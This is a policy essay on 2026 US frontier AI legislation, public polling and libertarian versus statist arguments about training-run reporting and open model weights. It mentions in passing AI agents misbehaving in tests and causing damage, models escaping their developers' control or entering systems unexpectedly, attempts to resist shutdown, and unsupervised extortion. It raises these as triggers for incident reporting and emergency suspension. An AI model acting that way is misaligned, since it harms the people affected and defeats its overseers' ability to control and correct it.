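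The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes no requirement to give notice of a particular training run. U.S. officials would know who the large developers were and would be told when something went wrong, but the EU would still be the only authority entitled to advance notice of a run.

The bill improves on California's SB 53 in incident reporting because it makes "loss of control" reportable even if nobody is hurt. But it does not define the phrase, so a company could argue that agents that misbehave during a test are still under control because the company can switch the test off.

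Other parts of the bill would have effects its drafters presumably don't intend. The middle tier requires both revenue and spending, so a company that raised $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, even though such a company is the most likely to keep a powerful model for its own use. Officials must also consider better algorithms when they review the bill's thresholds, but they may only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, as DeepSeek's R1 had shown eighteen months before.

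The licensed evaluator's task is harder still. It must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and suppose each life counts as $10 million. The expected loss is

10^-4 × 10^6 × 10^7 = $10^9,

or $1 billion a year, and a successful model could easily be worth more than that to its users. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model should probably fail. No existing test can tell those two chances apart. The evaluator's assumptions would therefore decide the result, and the evaluator is a firm the developer has hired.

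The bill's strongest provisions are those on emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline by letter.

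The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The case for a statute after the Fable order depended on a clause like that. But the clause covers only those grounds, so an administration could still send an export letter that cited diversion to foreign adversaries, roughly the reason Secretary Lutnick gave when he lifted the June controls.

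Publishing a model's weights remains legal under the bill. However, the bill requires a new risk assessment for a "substantial modification" and lists this as an example, so a developer that had sold a model as a service would have to report again before releasing the weights. An emergency order could stop the upload but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. However, employees can use the bill's incident channel, since it is open to the public, though the bill doesn't protect them from losing their jobs for doing so.

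### The November revision

Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The June draft and the July bill had both restricted states' power to add duties of their own. Her largest change is that the November version would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

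A federal floor, which lets states add their own rules, addresses critics' fear that Congress would replace California's law with something weaker. It also denies the industry most of what it hoped to get, because developers would still face different rules in California, New York and Illinois, with federal rules added. The dispute is over whether uniform rules would benefit anyone besides the developers who have to comply. The best argument that they would is that incident reports would be more useful, since four offices with four definitions of an incident will each get only part of the information. Congress could get much of that benefit by letting developers file a single report that goes to every office.

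### A judge instead of a secretary

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including published safety plans, incident reports to the Commerce Department, outside evaluators and a 72-hour deadline for an evaluator who finds an imminent danger. Baker Botts says the draft also protects whistleblowers, which the House bill does not.

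Anthropic's draft and the House bill differ on who may stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes, such as extortion, that a model commits without supervision.

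Anthropic had obvious reasons to want a judge involved after its experience in June, but the idea is sound whoever proposes it, because a judge has to hear evidence and courts can issue temporary orders within hours when they must. The weakness is that officials would need to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Krueger's remark to the Canadian parliament about tests applies here in reverse, since tests may show that a model can do something dangerous but give little evidence of whether it is about to. A judge who takes "imminent" seriously might refuse an order against agents like those of July, which did limited damage.

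The draft may be the stronger of the two on coverage. Anthropic based it on the June framework, which, according to Baker Botts, covers developers of very large models once their yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or their yearly AI research budget passes $1 billion. A developer of such models with no revenue would therefore be covered if its research budget were large enough.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Like the July version of that bill, Anthropic's proposal would override some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the proposal is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

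### Reports without a power to halt

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the plainest notification bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability instead of compute. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable events include attempts to resist shutdown, the theft of weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger models on its own. The department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. Under the bill, a developer would have to report some abilities before they had hurt anyone, and OpenAI's report on the July attack would have been due by 27 July.

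In October Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Trahan's revision addresses the same concern. A government that counts operations in training runs can miss a company whose models do a growing share of the research, which is by definition internal use. Choosing what to count is difficult because hours of AI labour and lines of AI-written code are easy to report but may mean little.

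The administration chose a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor for model safety, and to announce a process to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a committee of its board will aim to meet and review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

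These measures address what went wrong in July more directly than a compute threshold does, and they will start at least a year before the House bill's safety plans could be due. But the published schedule includes no information on who outside the company will read the auditor's findings, and a company that misses a date will face no penalty.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system through which companies give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders have told the companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new rules at their first meeting, according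 to a White House account that Stan cites, so companies have to guess what counts as delayed.

| Proposal | Who is informed | When | Who can halt a model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department, state attorneys general who opt in, and the public | At deployment and after incidents; larger developers also report risks from internal use | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time, with a hearing and court review | Legal; publication can require a new assessment and report |
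| FRONTIER Act, November revision | The same | Also when AI systems help to build new models | No change reported | No change reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department and the public | With new models, after major incidents, and within 72 hours of an evaluator's warning | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No special rule reported |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department; Congress in the gravest cases | Within seven days of discovery | No such power reported | No special rule reported |
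| White House Accord | The company's board and auditor; the task force plans a reporting system | Auditor by 31 December 2026, board review by 31 January 2027 | The company | No special rule reported |

### What the public was asked

In polls since 2023, most Americans have favoured more caution with AI. In summer 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In 2025 about 80 percent told Gallup they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, than develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. A 2026 Annenberg survey found that 65 percent, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*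 (Hendrix, 2026).

None of those questions covers notice of a training run or publishing weights. A person can think the government has done too little and still want her university to have open models. Required testing is popular when pollsters ask about it alone. In a 2024 poll for the Center for AI Safety, which backed SB 1047, 77 percent of Californians supported making companies test their models for safety risks. Few people oppose a precaution that is described without its costs, as this one was.

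The rival polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can change a poll's result. In late August 2024 the AI Policy Institute found 70 percent of Californians for the bill and 13 percent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent for and 46 percent against, a difference of 75 points in net support. The Chamber had told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and might cost small start-ups billions in fines. The final bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, so a first fine of $1 billion would have required a training run that cost $10 billion. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers mainly reflected how each poll described it.

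The same caution applies to the midterm elections of 3 November. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than runaway agents. The poll also doesn't show which way the issue moved their votes. The result is good evidence that politicians will want to be seen acting on AI, but it does little to support any particular clause of the FRONTIER Act.

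### What the new majorities can pass

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They can pass a bill through the House alone. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would have to find four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the result, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber:

290 − 259 = 31 more votes in the House, and

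67 − 56 = 11 more in the Senate.

A strict law that the president opposes is therefore very unlikely before 2029. That includes the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress has created a new agency. The bill also has a drafting problem. Its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and being able to enter secured systems without authorisation. If meeting one of them were enough, models that companies were already running in July would qualify.

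Incident reporting has the best chance of becoming law. Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and a framework from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell all include it, and Moran now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in September that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. The White House would give up little by signing such a bill, because its own task force is demanding prompt notification without a law that requires it.

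The bill could still fail over preemption, because the administration wants one national standard and Trahan's revision lets states set stricter ones. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January must start again. Democrats also have to decide who is in charge of AI policy. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and that some of the incoming chairs are lobbying against one.

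The majorities can investigate without the president's signature. Their committees can issue subpoenas from 3 January, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of what members have promised to investigate in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Companies' disclosure of safety incidents is already on the Democrats' agenda. Committees could also ask for the unpublished testing framework of August and the evidence behind the Fable order. Subpoenas are a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because they come after the fact and committees have to know what to ask for. But they may be the strongest tool Congress has for the next two years.

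The states have fewer obstacles. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and some Republicans also don't want to wait for Washington. One of them, Doug Fiefia, enters the Utah Senate in January. If he brings back his frontier bill, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override most of it, while the November version would let any stricter parts stand. Neither version is law yet. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving state office for the House of Representatives, where he wants federal safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

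## Libertarian and statist readings of the dispute

Most of the arguments in the dispute over AI come from the older one between small and big government, but the AI dispute is hard to reduce to that division. Doug Fiefia, who enters the Utah Senate in January 2027, is a Republican whose frontier AI bill died after a Republican White House opposed it. The thinkers who first made these arguments also often drew less convenient conclusions than the people who use them now.

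### Knowledge, permission and bootleggers

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be for sale. A planning board sees only statistics, which lump such facts together. He argued that prices make better use of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

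Hayek's argument that knowledge is dispersed is strong against letting officials decide who may have a model's weights, since no official knows what a hospital in Ohio or a programmer in Lagos would do with them. It is much weaker against notification, because a few companies hold the facts about a training run. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge best, though someone then has to choose the experts. Whether a model can write a working cyberattack is knowledge of that kind. Prices also don't reflect a model's danger to strangers unless courts or insurers make the developer pay for the harm. A Hayekian could still reply that a form full of numbers leaves out the engineers' judgement and gives officials false confidence.

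Adam Thierer, the R Street critic of the August testing framework, set out a more practical rule in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). People should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them in advance must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Courts and existing laws can deal with most problems as they appear. Thierer worries that a cautious regulator, focused on the accidents it can picture, will prevent inventions it has not imagined. The rule suits hosted models better than open weights, because a developer can correct a hosted model the next day but cannot make some of those corrections once the weights are released. For open weights, the argument then depends on whether the model falls under Thierer's exception for serious harm.

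Public choice theory assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the theory of bootleggers and Baptists in 1983, long before Andreessen applied it to AI companies. The theory was meant to explain why some regulations last. It does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink, but it does give a reason to examine how a rule affects competitors. A requirement to file a short notice, unlike a licensing requirement, gives a bootlegger little reason to lobby for it.

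### Libertarian reasons for oversight

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which libertarians still treat as a founding text. Its fourth chapter deals with actions that might violate someone's rights but probably won't. Nozick objected to permitting all such actions on the condition that the person responsible pays for any harm afterwards, because people would live in fear even if they expected payment, and nobody can compensate the dead. Yet banning every risk would mean banning driving. He admitted that the natural-rights tradition gives no clear point at which a small probability of harm becomes a violation.

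Robert Nozick proposed that people may ban a sufficiently dangerous activity if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. For example, a community that stops a man with epilepsy from driving should help with his taxi fares, but it owes nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

A follower of Nozick could support restricting the weights of a model that might help cause an engineered pandemic, because the people who would die have not agreed to its release. The danger would have to be large enough, and the public would have to compensate the clinics and start-ups that lost a useful tool. Subsidised access to a closed model might be enough. Neither supporters of restrictions nor their libertarian opponents often propose such compensation.

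Libertarians also have reason to fear an alliance between the state and a few AI companies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society keep each other in check. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, could push a country out of the corridor, leaving it with either a despotic state that watches everyone or a feeble one that has lost its authority to private groups with better AI. Hayek had already called monopoly a halfway house to central planning, and said few people like it when they see it. Someone with these fears might welcome public reports on large training runs but oppose a confidential channel between the companies and the security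 services.

### Bostrom, Hammond and Aschenbrenner

The broadest argument for state supervision applies to technology in general, not only to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If the urn contains a black ball, he argues, continued invention will make devastation extremely likely unless states become much better at preventive policing and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

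The preventive policing would have to be extraordinarily good. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a country of 340 million, one in a million is 340 people. If the police stopped 99 percent of them,

340 × 0.01 = 3.4

would still succeed, and each might destroy a city. To bring the expected number below one, the police would have to stop more than 99.7 percent. Bostrom describes what this might require, including a tag around every citizen's neck that sends sound and video to monitoring stations.

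He also describes a milder precaution for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that the public would not need to own the machines. A closed AI model follows the same pattern.

People who cite Bostrom in favour of mass surveillance go further than he does. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, acknowledges that a despot could use the same surveillance against rebels, and gives no overall verdict. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. For frontier AI, the disagreement is over whether a downloadable model could ever be a black ball. The trial with biology novices is weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 were not, but it doesn't show whether later models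 are.

Samuel Hammond's argument should trouble libertarians more, because he shares many of their aims. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their walls with lead, or create an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. If dangerous abilities spread faster than defences, he expects frightened people to demand such an authority. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans accepted airport searches and wider surveillance, and most of these measures remained after the fear had faded. Hammond considers open-source AI an essential check on monopoly, but warns that releasing everything as soon as possible could bring about the police state that open-source advocates fear. He wants oversight of how companies deploy frontier models, but not a pause.

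This argument has no natural limit, because officials can defend almost any control as the way to avoid a worse one later. It works best for measures that would plausibly prevent the first disaster, which a requirement only to give notice of training would not. Hammond also doubts that government can keep up. *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025), a repost of his list, predicts that Congress will have to legislate at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI law.

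Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went furthest toward the statist position in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps run through defence contracts with the leading companies. He says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend a government project. But he expects AI systems much smarter than people to be decisive weapons, and thinks no chief executive should command one. He argues that private companies can't keep such systems from Chinese spies, and that courts, laws and military norms developed over centuries restrain a government better than a company's board restrains its chief executive.

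Aschenbrenner has a point about boards, since OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. His trust in the state's restraints looks less justified after June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two models offline by private letter and no judge reviewed the decision. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation. So far the forecast is partly right, because the federal government has a Super Intelligence Force and a voluntary accord, but the companies are still private competitors.

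### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to find a position between the two camps in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He thinks delaying most technology is very harmful, but that AI is an exception that deserves unusual care. Unchained quotes his complaint that both those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

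Vitalik Buterin's alternative is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He argues that inventors should speed up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and air filters that stop infections, ahead of those that help attackers. For AI he would begin with liability rules. Bitcoinist quotes him as favouring a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware if those rules proved too weak. The most powerful chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, which could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

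Oddly, a decentraliser is proposing a stronger switch than anything in the FRONTIER Act, though no single official could use it or aim it at one disliked company. But the plan would need the chipmakers' help and China's consent. Defensive acceleration is also hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, since the same ability helps both attackers and defenders.

### Four combinations

People have taken nearly every combination of positions on reporting training runs and publishing model weights. The table is based on what each person or body proposed, enacted or said at the time shown. "Report" includes registration and incident reports as well as notice of a training run.

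| | Publishing weights is free by default | Publishing the most dangerous weights needs approval, or the state keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers must report** | European Union, AI Act; Biden administration, 2024; Scott Wiener, SB 53; Trahan and Obernolte, FRONTIER Act; Lina Khan, 2024 (on partnerships, not training) | Altman, 2023; Romney, Reed, Moran and King, 2024; Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025; Aschenbrenner, 2024 |
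| **No duty to report** | Andreessen, 2023; Trump administration, 2025 | Trump administration, summer 2026, in part |

Dario Amodei falls between the columns because he opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests, which would be pointless if nobody could fail them. The Cato Institute belongs in the left column but has no row because its case for open models doesn't address reports of training.

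The bottom right cell is nearly empty because a government that wants to stop dangerous weights from getting out has to know who has them. The Trump administration came closest to fitting that cell in 2026, when it restricted two closed models and discussed restricting Chinese open ones but did not require American developers to report their training.

The people in the top left cell support open weights for very different reasons. Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, distrusts monopolies and argued in 2024 that open-weight models could help start-ups compete. That January she had also ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to give the commission information about their investments and partnerships. Andreessen supports open weights because he distrusts the government. In March 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, called open source the solution to left-wing bias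 in AI.

Some supporters of a strong state want open weights too. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, published its Falcon models in 2023. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, with its training data and code. A country that holds the weights doesn't depend on a foreign company or its government. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, points out that Chinese models made up 41 percent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. Although it is conservative, the think tank describes its own plan for scheduled American releases as a market intervention.

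Concern for national power can also lead to the opposite conclusion. A writer for the magazine Palladium, formerly at the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that companies hosting free models can undercut the labs that pay for training. If those labs then invest less, the American military may become weaker.

### One reporting rule, four verdicts

Suppose a law requires developers to notify a federal office before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but gives the office no power to stop them.

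Strict libertarians reject mandatory registration even if the form takes five minutes to fill in. They argue that the developer has attacked and threatened nobody, so the state has no right to demand anything from it under threat of a fine. Better evidence of danger wouldn't change their minds much. They also expect officials to use the registry for other purposes, and the June order makes that fear hard to dismiss.

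A Nozickian's answer depends on how large the risk is. If training is about as dangerous as ordinary manufacturing, she sides with the strict libertarian. If it might kill thousands of strangers, she thinks the state could forbid it outright and may therefore ask for a report. The public could easily compensate the developer, since a $100,000 filing is less than a tenth of a percent of the cost of a $140 million training run. But she would still want to know how the report protects anyone.

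For a national-security statist, the price is trivial. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and officials value each life at $10 million. A $100,000 report pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by

10^5 ÷ (10^6 × 10^7) = 10^-8,

or one in 100 million. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so this sum can't prove that the report works. The statist's real concern is enforcement. Moonshot would not file, DeepSeek's R1 would fall below the threshold, and an American company could lie unless inspectors checked its data centres. He supports the rule as a beginning and complains that it lacks a power to halt.

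An anti-monopolist's position depends partly on who can read the reports. She likes that the threshold spares small developers. She would vote for a public register, because it would show which companies control frontier training, but she could well vote against a confidential file shared between five companies and an intelligence agency, because it might strengthen their relationship.

Much of the public debate concerns the size of the risk, but if new evidence convinced all four that the risk was negligible, only the Nozickian would need to change her vote. The statist would still want a list of strategic assets, and the anti-monopolist would still want to know who dominates the market. Publishing every report could win over the anti-monopolist but lose the statist, who wants to keep details from China.

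### Who changed position

Beliefs about the state usually change slowly. Positions on AI have changed fast.

| | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on oversight | Asked for licensing | Opposed SB 1047; sought relief from state laws | Asked for a tougher California law and mandatory national rules |
| OpenAI on weights | Kept GPT-4 closed | Published gpt-oss | Signed the July letter for open weights |
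| Meta on oversight | Joined voluntary White House commitments | Opposed SB 1047; refused the European code | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Meta on weights | Gave LLaMA to researchers, then Llama 2 to businesses | Published Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models; became more cautious | Kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed; planned to publish 1.2 |
| Trump administration on oversight | Not in office | Revoked the federal reporting duty | Arranged voluntary tests; forced two models offline; demanded prompt notice of breaches |
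| Trump administration on weights | Not in office | Supported open models | Discussed restricting Chinese open models |

OpenAI has reversed itself on both questions. In March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Neither man had announced a change in his view of the state's role, and OpenAI's commercial position, now that it had a free rival, explains the reversal better than philosophy does. Its requests for stricter rules in 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in, so embarrassment and a new view of the danger are both plausible motives.

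Meta has been more consistent on oversight than on releasing model weights. It has accepted voluntary promises and resisted binding rules, but its position on weights shifted as its models became more valuable to keep private.

The Trump administration is the hardest to place on a line from libertarian to statist, and "nationalist" describes its position better than either label. It opposed a modest Utah disclosure bill, then used one of the strongest powers any American government has used against an AI company. It has consistently defended the federal executive's freedom to act and the race against China, which Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* gives as Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown.

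Republican state legislators don't fit the libertarian-statist divide either. Fiefia has also written a law that lets people move their social media data to rival services, Broadband Breakfast reports, and he leads a task force on state AI policy with a Democrat from Vermont. In Michigan, another Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced a bill in 2025 requiring large developers to adopt safety and security protocols. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that seventeen Republican governors opposed that year's proposed ban on state AI laws. A conservative who wants decisions made at the state level can support a state reporting law and oppose a federal one.

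The libertarian and statist framings help predict whether a person will demand proof of harm or proof of safety. They are poor at predicting which laws that person will support, because they leave out trust in companies and rivalry between countries and between levels of government.

### Does ideology predict support for regulation?

The best international evidence is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. People who considered AI risky were more likely to support regulation, as were people who knew more about AI.

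Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary policies that differed at random. Putting safety before innovation made a policy 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while giving control to government rather than companies had only about a quarter of that effect. Americans also preferred government control, despite the country's libertarian reputation. But the choices concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so they don't show what people think about requiring notice of a training run. Left-right ideology is also a rough measure of attitudes to the state, since Khan and Vance would be far apart on a left-right scale.

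In American polls, the gap between the parties depends on the question. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a May poll in which 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public before innovation. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a six-point gap, 85 to 79 percent, on creating a federal agency for AI. The gap was 21 points in a Georgia poll reported in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), where 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more government regulation rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves. The Georgia question comes closest to making people choose between state and market, and ideology seems to matter more when they have to choose.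 The samples differ, though, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

Eichen and colleagues polled Americans in April 2025 and found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party had no significant effect on support once they accounted for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. Because they accounted for ideology, this result can't show that ideology makes no difference.

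Republicans' distrust of technology companies may help explain why so many of them support regulation. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, only 18 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation.

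Politicians may be more divided than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulation rose between the surveys, but Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats, including on safety. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Voters often follow their own party's politicians on issues that already divide the parties, so the agreement in the polls could shrink if party leaders make AI regulation a test of loyalty.
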